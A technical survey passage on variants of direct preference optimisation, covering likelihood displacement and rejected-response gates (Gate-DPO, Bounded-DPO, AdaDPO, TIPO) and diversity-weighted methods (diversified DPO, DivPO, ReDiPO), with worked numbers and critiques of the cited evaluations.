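If the model can write new responses and a trustworthy judge can rank them, collecting new pairs should come before weighting old ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's pairs with a mixture of the model's own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's, plain DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 20.6% to 37.9% on Mistral-7B and from 28.2% to 44.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas weighting the old pairs had added 3.8 and 5.6 points. Part of the larger gain came from GPT-4 Turbo's responses and labels. Mistral did slightly worse with only its own responses than with other models' responses, so a weak model still needs good responses from elsewhere. Where judging is expensive, a developer can first collect new responses for the prompts with the lowest scores under the current model, and add MetaAPO's learned weights only if selecting prompts this way proves too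 crude.

When fresh samples are unavailable, WPO is a sensible first choice for off-policy data with fairly reliable labels. It needs no outside scores and almost no extra computation, and it has the best evidence across repeated runs. Omni-DPO is an option if the dataset already includes good quality scores, but its steep performance factor is risky when many labels are wrong, because mislabelled pairs look like pairs the model has yet to learn.

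For noisy labels, the detached weight σ(βΔ) takes one line of code and makes a good baseline. PACMR-DPO's extra passes are easiest to justify when a hand-checked sample suggests that well over 30% of labels are wrong, but relabelling, or keeping only pairs on which several judges agree, may then be a better use of the same resources. A developer with about three times the compute needed for a DPO run can calculate held-out losses as Gao and colleagues do. These losses are useful even if the developer drops no pairs, because they show which labels to check first. If the labels are correct, the share of difficult pairs to remove should be tuned for each model, and a larger model can probably be trained on more of them.

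## Gates that limit the push against rejected responses

In many DPO runs, the push against the rejected response is so strong that the chosen response loses probability too. A sample weight can't correct this imbalance because it scales both halves of the pair's update equally. Several recent methods therefore change the balance between the halves, usually with a gate on the rejected response's half.

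### How both responses can lose probability

The change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began is r_w = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)], and r_l is the same change for the rejected response. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between them, the implicit margin Δ = r_w − r_l. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogues. On average, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. Δ therefore grew by 14.45, which lowers the loss, even though a typical chosen response became about 150,000 times less probable. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, that is a fall of about 11% in the probability of each token.

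Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw token scores (logits) into probabilities, largely determines where the lost probability goes. A gradient descent step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability changes every logit. The rejected token's logit falls in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1.

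| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 80% | +0.80 | 89.3% |
| Chosen | 12% | +0.12 | 6.8% |
| Another | 7% | +0.07 | 3.8% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token had only 1% of the probability, so most of the most likely token's gain came from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland (*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, 2024) call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that it occurs even in simple logistic regression and is stronger when the rejected output is already unlikely or the model is already confident. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning.

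To find out where the probability went during DPO, Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's most probable token after each prefix of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, while almost every other response they tracked became less likely. A model that concentrates probability on its most probable tokens in this way can start repeating phrases.

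DPO also pushes the chosen response up, so squeezing alone doesn't explain why its probability falls. If the two responses differed in only one token and each logit could move freely, the two pushes would cancel for all other tokens, and the chosen token would gain probability. But once the responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so nothing cancels the squeezing along the rejected response. Both responses also depend on the same network parameters, so an update to one affects the other.

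Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a formula for this interaction. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, and d_w and d_l the coefficients on the two halves of the update. For a small step,

change in log π(y_w | x) ∝ d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩,

change in log π(y_l | x) ∝ d_w⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l‖s_l‖².

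The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is usually positive, because the responses share a prompt and much of their language. Suppose ‖s_w‖ is 1, ‖s_l‖ is 1.5 and the inner product is 1.2. DPO has d_w = d_l, so with both at 1 the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Reducing d_l to 0.7 makes the chosen response rise by 0.16 while the rejected one still falls by 0.38. But if d_l is only 0.018, both responses rise, and the rejected one rises faster. In this example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only when d_l / d_w is between 0.53 and 0.83, so a gate can reduce d_l too much as well as too little.

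Displacement matters most when the probability goes to something harmful. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as rewordings of the preferred one.

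A large fall in a response's total log-probability can also come from a few tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had changed by less than 2.5, whereas the worst-affected token in a response had typically lost about 10. This helps to explain why DPO often improves a model's writing even as the chosen responses become less likely. A fall in chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's outputs, but it doesn't prove that they have got worse.

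### How Gate-DPO works

Gate-DPO, the method of Mouiche and Bahi, weakens the push against a rejected response that the current model already finds improbable. It measures how probable the response is with one of two statistics of the probabilities p_t that the model assigns to the response's tokens. The sequence-level statistic is their geometric mean, the same length-normalised probability that WPO uses. The token-level statistic is their 10% quantile, the value that a tenth of the tokens fall below, so it can detect a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide. Even with the token-level statistic, all tokens in a response share a single gate.

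The gate is

g = σ(α[s − τ]),

where s is the statistic, τ is the threshold at which the gate equals 0.5, and α sets how abruptly it changes. As with WPO's weights, the code detaches g. The default α is 50, and τ is 0.10 for the sequence-level statistic and 0.005 for the token-level one.

| Value of s | Sequence-level gate | Token-level gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.438 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.679 |
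| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.905 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.991 |
| 0.20 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

Since s can't be negative, the gate is always at least σ(−ατ). This minimum is about 0.7% with the sequence-level defaults and 43.8% with the token-level ones, so the token-level gate removes at most about 56% of the rejected term.

The gate multiplies the rejected log-ratio inside the loss:

L = −log σ(β[r_w − g·r_l]).

In this position, the gate g multiplies the rejected half of the gradient and also changes the coefficient that both halves share, because the sigmoid now contains a smaller margin. Take a pair with β = 0.1, r_w = 1 and r_l = −20. In plain DPO, βΔ = 2.1, so the coefficient is 0.1 × σ(−2.1), or about 0.011, on both sides. If the rejected response's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.02, the sequence-level gate is 0.018. The sigmoid then contains 0.1 × (1 + 0.36) = 0.136, which raises the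 shared coefficient to 0.047. The chosen side's coefficient is therefore 0.047, and the rejected side's is 0.018 × 0.047 = 0.0008, about a thirteenth of its value under DPO.

| Version | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| Gate of 0.018 inside the loss | 0.0466 | 0.0008 |
| Gate of 0.018 on the gradient only | 0.0109 | 0.0002 |
| Gate of 0.438 inside the loss | 0.0274 | 0.0120 |

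A gate applied only to the gradient would leave the push on the chosen response at 0.011. A gate inside the loss prevents the fall in r_l from counting as success, so the model keeps learning from the chosen response. In the last row, the token-level gate at its floor surprisingly pushes harder against this rejected response than DPO does, but the push on the chosen response also more than doubles.

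A strong gate also makes the method resemble supervised fine-tuning. As g approaches 0, the loss becomes −log σ(βr_w), which only pushes up the probability of the chosen response. Because the responses share parameters, this can also raise the probability of the rejected response, as in the example with d_l = 0.018. In one of Mouiche and Bahi's LLaMA-7B runs, the rejected responses gained 2.17 log units with the token-level gate and 0.15 without it.

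### Gate-DPO compared with other remedies

Mouiche and Bahi used Pythia-410M to compare the gate with three other changes to the loss. With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. Cal-DPO adds two squared penalties to DPO's loss, which pull r_w towards 5 and r_l towards −5. DPO-Shift multiplies r_l by a coefficient that follows one schedule for the whole dataset. The figures below are average changes in log-probability, and the last column covers unrelated or scrambled text.

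| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO's margin is about 40% smaller than DPO's, but it makes chosen responses more likely. The smaller margin is not necessarily a weakness, since most of DPO's extra margin came from pushing rejected responses further down. But Cal-DPO also reversed the fall in chosen likelihood without using a gate, and IPO removed most of that fall. Adding a gate to Cal-DPO raised the likelihood of chosen responses by only another 0.5 to 0.6 log units. The evidence therefore supports limiting how far r_l can fall more strongly than it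 supports using this particular gate to do so.

Gate-DPO's leads of 0.14 and 0.27 over Cal-DPO are also small next to the variation between experiments. In a separate test of the gate's settings, with the same model, dataset and amount of training, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses by 4.84 log units instead of 11.90, and sequence-level gating raised it by 3.50 instead of 1.17.

The sign of the effect is more reliable, since chosen responses gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But the need for a gate varied. With plain DPO on HH, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Displacement is therefore worth measuring in an ordinary DPO run before adding anything to prevent it.

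The comparison doesn't show that the gate has to vary from pair to pair. The average gate was about 0.6 to 0.7 with either statistic, so the natural control is a constant coefficient of 0.65 on every rejected log-ratio. DPO-Shift is the closest baseline, but its results are so near DPO's that its coefficient probably stayed close to 1. The missing control matters more because the token-level gate, which distinguishes little between very unlikely responses, raised the probability of the chosen responses slightly more than the sequence-level gate did.

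Mouiche and Bahi also used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare outputs from gated and ungated models. The gated version won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so even the highest rate is only about two standard errors above 50%. The 32 wins are also not independent, because the comparisons share prompts and baselines, and both judges assessed the same models. They ran each comparison twice, but with the same random seeds.

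The reported percentages also don't fit the stated protocol. Judges had to choose one response, so 60 judgements could give 51.7% or 53.3%, but not 52.0%. They picked the response closer in meaning to a reference answer. Output quality was low, and many responses from both kinds of model were repetitive. In one example, the DPO answer described the sea as "flat" more than 50 times, and GPT-5.4 preferred it to a gated answer about building a 3D model. These win rates are weak evidence that gating improves a model's writing.

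In a WPO ablation, weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, which is better evidence for the underlying idea. But WPO's weight shrinks both the push toward the chosen response and the push against the rejected one, so the result doesn't show that gating only the push against the rejected response is better.

Other remedies change the data or the form of the loss. Ren and Sutherland trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses during supervised fine-tuning, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with the usual one when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was. In Mouiche and Bahi's test of this remedy, chosen likelihood still fell by 12.20, no less than with DPO alone.

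Razin and colleagues instead removed pairs whose two responses had similar representations in the model. This prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Their filter can catch cases that Gate-DPO misses, because two similar responses can interfere with each other while both are still probable and the gate is open.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits the rejected term without a separate gate. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref. If λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the margin, so the model has to raise the chosen response's probability to widen the margin further. The gradient on the rejected side is also multiplied by λu / (λu + 1 − λ), where u is the response's probability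 relative to the reference model. With the same λ, this factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.05 once the response is 20 times less likely. The push in Bounded-DPO therefore depends on how far a response's probability has fallen during training, whereas in Gate-DPO it depends on the current probability. A borrowed response that was improbable from the beginning would get a weak push from Gate-DPO but an ordinary one from Bounded-DPO until its probability had fallen further.

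### AdaDPO: a stronger push on the chosen response

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the imbalance by changing the coefficient on the chosen response instead of the rejected one. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected probability is five times as large as its gradient with respect to the chosen one, because the derivative of log P is 1/P. Multiplying the chosen coefficient by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 makes the two gradients equal in size.

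This imbalance arises when gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are already equal, as Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge, and the update to the network's parameters is the same either way. In practice, AdaDPO favours the chosen response by design as the model learns to separate the pair.

The version they tested uses averages per token and a ceiling of 2:

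β_w = β · min[2, exp(r_w / |y_w| − r_l / |y_l|)].

AdaDPO's loss is −log σ(β_w r_w − βr_l), with β_w detached. For the pair with r_w = 1 and r_l = −20, two 200-token responses give a ratio of e^0.105 = 1.11. The coefficients are then about 0.012 on the chosen side and 0.011 on the rejected side, almost the same as in DPO. The ceiling limits the chosen side's coefficient to twice the rejected side's, whereas the sequence-level gate made it 55 times as large. AdaDPO also responds to relative movement rather than to whether the rejected response is unlikely. If a pair has moved in the wrong direction, the ratio is below 1, which weakens the push on the chosen response.

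Both methods were used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β. This is a fairer comparison than tuning only the new method.

| Result | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Best raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |

AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Its gain in the best scores is about one standard error, and the Arena-Hard results slightly favour DPO. AdaDPO may reduce the advantage that DPO gives to long answers, but these results show little improvement in overall quality. The conference abstract for *AdaDPO* calls the experiments preliminary.

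The ablation of the ceiling is also evidence against balancing the gradients exactly. With β = 0.01, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with a ceiling of 2, 38.4% with a ceiling of 5 and 34.9% with a ceiling of 10. The win rate fell even though a higher ceiling lets the method get closer to its intended balance. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues describe the method as robust for ceilings from 1.5 to 2.5, but the win rate at 2.5 was 40.5%, 3.7 points lower than at 2. They did not test whether AdaDPO stops the chosen responses from losing probability.

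### TIPO: skipping steps that only fill a gap

Some comparisons contain parts that express no preference. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, trained an agent that operates phone apps to suit either a user who puts privacy first or one who puts convenience first. Each pair contains two sequences of actions for the same task. The privacy-first sequence is often longer because it includes steps such as refusing a permission or logging out. To compare the sequences step by step, the team inserted a placeholder, "no_action", wherever the shorter one had no matching step.

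TIPO has a gate m that is 0 if the chosen step is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. It also gives each step an importance weight a, based on how much better the chosen step suits the user's preference according to a set of scoring rules. The loss for a step is −log σ(m·a·βΔ), with Δ computed for that step alone. When m = 0, the loss is constant and the step has no effect, so the gate filters both responses.

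The weight is also inside the sigmoid, so it acts as a separate β for each step rather than as a sample weight. A step with a = 0.25 starts with a quarter of the usual push, but that push takes four times the usual margin to fade. Steps that suit the user equally well have a weight of 0, which filters them out.

Lin and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a 3-billion-parameter model. The scores measure how closely the agent followed the behaviour each type of user prefers, and compliance is the average of these scores.

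| Version | Privacy-first users | Convenience-first users | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.20 | 35.67 | 31.94 |
| Gate only | 29.84 | 41.20 | 35.52 |
| Weight only | 40.54 | 37.32 | 38.93 |
| Both | 42.85 | 49.59 | 46.22 |

Used alone, the gate mainly helped with convenience-first users, and the weight mainly helped with privacy-first users. The gate's result makes sense because convenience-first sequences tend to be shorter and therefore contain most of the chosen placeholders. Together, they added 14.3 points, more than the 10.6-point sum of their separate gains. The share of completed steps barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.6%.

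This ablation is more informative than comparing the full method with DPO alone, but the test set was small. Another measure, the share of tasks on which the agent behaved differently for the two users, rose from 59.26% to 66.67%, or from 16 to 18 of 27 tasks. The team does not report how much results varied between runs, so the extra benefit from combining the parts could be partly due to chance.

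TIPO's gate needs no threshold because the placeholders can be identified from the data, but it can discard useful information. If a user who puts convenience first would skip a logout, the placeholder paired with that logout reflects a real preference. Where this matters, one could train on a decision to omit the step instead of dropping the comparison.

### Setting and monitoring a gate

If a gate depends on the model's probabilities, its settings should suit the model and the data. One can start by computing s for a sample of rejected responses under the initial model, which requires only a forward pass. The threshold τ should lie within the range of these values. In Mouiche and Bahi's main experiments, the default thresholds activated the gate on roughly 20–45% of examples. That range is a reasonable starting point but not a target.

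The next choice is the floor, which α and τ determine together. A floor of f requires ατ = log[(1 − f) / f]. For a floor of 10%, ατ must be 2.2, so α = 22 when τ = 0.10 but α = 440 when τ = 0.005. The token-level default of α = 50 is therefore much too small to suppress most of the rejected term. A larger α also narrows the transition, because the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as s increases by 4.4/α.

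A deep floor may not be necessary. When Mouiche and Bahi raised α from 10 to 90, the sequence-level floor fell from 27% to about 0.01%, but the gain in chosen log-probability stayed between 3.31 and 3.87. Varying τ had a larger effect. With the sequence-level gate, the gain was 3.50 at τ = 0.10, 5.13 at 0.15 and 5.79 at 0.20. Chosen log-probability is a poor criterion for selecting τ because the gain was still rising at the highest value tested. Maximising it would lead to a gate that suppresses nearly every rejected response and leaves only the push on the chosen ones. It would be better to select τ by the quality of the model's outputs on separate prompts and its accuracy on held-out pairs.

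The training log should include the minimum, median and upper quantiles of g, as well as the changes in chosen and rejected log-probability. The mean of g alone is misleading. A mean of 0.65 could come from a gate that selects pairs, with values near 0 for a third of them and near 1 for the rest, or from a gate that stays close to 0.65 for all pairs and is therefore almost the same as a constant coefficient.

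If the gate never closes, its values stay near 1 and the log-probability curves follow those of an ungated run. When Mouiche and Bahi lowered the sequence-level threshold τ to 0.03 on Pythia-410M after extended supervised fine-tuning, the gate barely activated and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 5.42. The remedy is to raise τ, if the ungated run has a displacement problem.

If the gate never opens, its values stay at the floor from the first steps. With a low floor, the likelihood of the rejected responses stops falling or begins to rise, and accuracy on held-out pairs may stall while the likelihood of the chosen responses keeps rising. Lowering τ restores the push against rejected responses. With a high floor, such as the token-level default, the fault is harder to notice because the model still learns from both responses. The gate values sit in a narrow band just above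 0.44, and lowering τ at the same α only moves the band towards 0.5. The gate then needs a higher α to treat rejected responses differently from one another.

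## Weights that favour rare responses

Preference training tends to make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. This is harmless when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem when someone wants ten different story ideas. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every answer described nearly the same creature, a translucent child spirit with a name such as Hollow Echo or Hollow Glimmer. Several methods try to keep responses varied by giving extra weight to good ones that differ from the rest.

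### Why preference training narrows a model's outputs

DPO aims for a model that multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r / β), so small differences in the reward r become large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives ten stories a probability of 10% each, and one story scores 0.3 higher than the others. With β = 0.1, that story becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as each of the others, and its probability rises to 69%. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, readers would prefer it to another story only 57% of the time.

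Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so if one was 50 times rarer than the other, it stays 50 times rarer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, add that without the penalty for leaving the reference model, a model could maximise reward by always giving the same one of several equally good responses.

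The squeezing effect adds to the problem by moving probability towards text that is already likely under the model. The labels may also contribute, since Samuel and colleagues cite research showing that annotators tend to prefer typical responses.

Some good responses may already be rare before preference training begins. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback left models less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models that went through the same three training stages and found that they lost diversity at different stages.

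### Diversified DPO

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) weight each pair by how unusual its chosen response is. An embedding model turns every response to a prompt into a vector. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, and a response's deviation is its average distance from the other responses to the prompt.

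The method then rescales the deviations for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and multiplies them by a constant so that they add up to the number of responses. With δ_w for the chosen response's rescaled deviation, the loss is

L = −δ_w log σ(βΔ).

Take four stories written for one prompt.

| Story | Raw deviation | Rescaled to 0–1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
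| B | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.55 | 1 | 3.13 |

Story D's raw deviation is less than twice story A's, but D ends up with 78% of the total weight and A with none. The method therefore also filters the training data, because a pair in which A is preferred has no effect on training, however good A is.

The rescaling gives the four stories an average weight of 1, but the loss uses only the chosen stories' weights. The average weight of the two pairs is 1.88 if C and D win and 0.13 if A and B win. Prompts whose best stories are unusual therefore have more influence. The rejected story's deviation does not affect the pair's weight, so if D beats C, training pushes C down with a weight of 3.13 even though C is the second most unusual story.

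Chung and colleagues apply the same weight to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which starts from a base model and needs no reference model. ORPO's loss has one term that raises the probability of the chosen response and another that compares the odds of the two responses. The diversified version multiplies both terms by δ_w.

### The story-writing experiment

The data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. The training set had 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts. Each story appeared in one pair, with the more upvoted story as the chosen response. Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which had no chat training.

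The method measured deviation with two embedding models, one for meaning and one for style. A third version combined the two deviations by taking the square root of their product, so a story that was the most typical in either meaning or style had a weight of zero.

For the evaluation, each model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A reward model trained on upvotes scored their quality, and the average distance between the four stories measured their diversity. Compared with plain DPO, weighting by meaning or by style made the stories more diverse in that respect, and the combined weight made them more diverse in both. Quality fell for Llama with the meaning weight and for Mistral with the style weight, but otherwise held steady or rose. With the combined weight, Llama's stories were almost as diverse as the human ones. The ORPO results were similar.

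These diversity scores favour the method because its weights come from the same embedding models. The quality score is rough, since its rank correlation with the actual votes was only 0.51. Comparisons by people avoid both problems. The judges were five of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written which stories. For each of 50 prompts, three of them compared two sets of four stories, and the majority decided. The percentages below leave out undecided cases.

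| Diversified DPO against | Question | Diversified DPO | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Which set is more diverse? | 100% | 0% |
| Plain DPO | Which set has the best story? | 50% | 34% |
| Plain DPO | Which set is more diverse? | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with GPT-4o provides little evidence about the weight's effect, because plain DPO on the same data was already more diverse than GPT-4o by the automatic measures, even when GPT-4o's prompt included its earlier stories and instructions to write something different. Much of the advantage over GPT-4o must come from the Reddit stories or from starting with a base model.

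Against plain DPO, the difference in quality was not statistically significant, but the difference in diversity was. Chung and colleagues report p < 0.001 for diversity, from a test that treats the two percentages as independent. A sign test on the 44 prompts with a clear winner gives p of about 0.01, which is still significant. The judges agreed only slightly on diversity in this comparison. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.95 for diversity against GPT-4o.

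The judges also read 100-word summaries, not the stories, so they could not compare the prose. Asking which set contains the best story favours a varied set, because four different attempts are more likely to include an excellent one than four similar attempts of the same average quality.

The diversified model may get some of its variety by ignoring the prompt. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or heir who doubts himself, and the fourth was about a newly promoted manager with similar doubts. The diversified model's stories included one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, but also one about a couple sheltering from a storm, whose one-sentence summary doesn't mention a king.

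### Adding novelty, surprise and quality

Diversity is only one part of creativity, so Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to

w = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality.

All four scores describe the chosen response and run from 0 to 1, and the λs set their importance. Diversity is again the average distance from other responses, but here only from other preferred ones. Surprise measures how improbable the response is under a separate language model, and quality is a reward model's score. Novelty measures how much the average distance between words in the response differs from that in the other responses. A difference in either direction counts, so a response with an unusually uniform vocabulary also scores as novel.

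Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 42,058 pairs from psychological tests of human creativity. A model trained with one of the scores usually did best on that score. Adding the quality term raised quality but lowered the other score. In 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions, people found the version with diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than every baseline, including plain DPO and GPT-4o. The version with all four terms did slightly worse. The comparisons used only four prompts, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

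The team also tried values of λ from 0.5 to 2, and 0.5 mostly worked best. When only one term is active, changing its λ just rescales all the weights, so the test is weak evidence of how strongly to favour unusual responses.

The new models also gave unsafe or toxic responses more often, even when not prompted for them. The full dataset includes tests of malevolent creativity, so the weights may not be the cause.

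### Selecting rare responses instead of weighting them

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, builds diversity into the choice of pairs. It samples many responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and forms a top pool and a bottom pool. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold ρ is 30%, the top pool holds the responses that score at least 7 and the bottom pool holds those that score at most 3. The most unusual response in the top pool becomes the chosen one, and the most common response in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one. Ordinary DPO then trains on the pair. Unlike diversified DPO, DivPO ensures that the rejected response is a common one, but it discards most of the responses it samples.

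A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words or if another language model rates it as unusual. Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO by prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 10,000 random people, each with a name, birthplace and job. Before training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The share of distinct values, averaged over the three attributes, was 24% before training, 20% after DPO and 46% after DivPO with the low-probability criterion.

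The paper's headline figure for stories, a 74.6% gain in diversity over DPO, was measured on lists of five story keywords. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full stories, DivPO's stories contained only 15% more distinct words than DPO's at the same threshold. When Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with diversified DPO on the Reddit data, DivPO's diversity was usually only slightly above plain DPO's and always below diversified DPO's, though its quality was often slightly higher.

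Samuel and colleagues found no benefit from DivPO on three chat models. They argue that a chat model's own samples may no longer contain the rare answers that DivPO needs. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore also samples 16 answers per prompt from the base model. The chat model rewrites these in its own style while keeping the idea, and filters remove unsafe and poor answers. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and labels the more distinctive one as chosen. An answer's distinctiveness is its distance to the most similar other answer. ReDiPO keeps the quarter of pairs that differ most in distinctiveness and runs ordinary DPO on them.

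The next table shows how many of ten answers were meaningfully different on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended prompts.

| Model | Base | Chat | Plain DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO's differences from the chat models are all within the margin of error, while ReDiPO's gains are far outside it. Choosing random pairs from the same filtered answers gave OLMo a score of only 5.76, so adding the base model's answers is not enough without a preference for distinctive ones. Leaving out the rewriting step gave 6.64. The ablation doesn't show how much the base model's answers contribute, because every run included them.

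DivPO sometimes works on chat models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with it raised the average embedding distance between responses from 0.16 to 0.27 over four benchmarks. The two teams used different models, training prompts and measures of diversity. Samuel and colleagues also selected responses by their average token probability, which may favour odd wording over new ideas. In the test where the model generates random people, by contrast, an improbable response usually means a different name, city or job.

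Diversified DPO increased diversity when Samuel and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on Reddit stories. The model gave 6.83 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO on the same prompts. But its accuracy at following exact instructions was 57%, compared with 82% for the original chat model, and harmful requests succeeded 30% of the time instead of 4%. Training a chat model on Reddit fiction could cause this damage by itself, and without a plain DPO run on the same stories, we can't tell how much the weight contributed to it.

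### What embedding distance can miss

Diversified DPO depends on the average distance between responses. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* that this average can be high even when the responses contain only two ideas. They propose a different measure of diversity, the determinant of the matrix L of similarities between responses. This determinant is the squared volume that the response vectors span, and it is zero if two responses are identical.

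Suppose four answers form two clusters. Answers in the same cluster are 0.02 apart, and answers in different clusters are 0.9 apart. Another four answers each express a different idea, and every pair is 0.5 apart.

| Answers | Average distance | det(L) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 0.61 | 0.0016 | 2.22 |
| Four ideas | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.47 |

The two clusters are more diverse by average distance, but the four ideas are far more diverse by the determinant. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues use the determinant measure in DQO, a reinforcement learning method that adds it to the reward. They add the identity matrix I to keep the logarithm from falling without limit when answers are nearly identical. This preserves the order of the two sets but makes the difference between their scores much smaller.

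They tested both measures by training a model to recommend a city to visit and sampling it 100 times. Training on reward alone produced Tokyo 97 times. With average distance as the diversity term, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers, and only two other cities appeared. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, but three of them made up 86 of the answers. This is a single prompt, but the result with average distance matches what the objection predicts.

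DQO's model writes new answers during training, so it can learn to form two clusters. Diversified DPO trains on fixed responses, but using average distance can still give a rare response too little weight. For example, a prompt might have five nearly identical stories about a rescue, five about a betrayal and one that combines the two themes. The rescue and betrayal stories are a distance of 1 apart, and the mixed story is 0.5 from each of them. The mixed story's deviation is 0.50, while every other story's is 0.55. After rescaling, the mixed story has a weight of 0 and the other ten have a weight of 1.1 each. Distance to the nearest neighbour, as in ReDiPO, would correctly give the mixed story the highest score, but a rare idea that appears twice would score close to zero.

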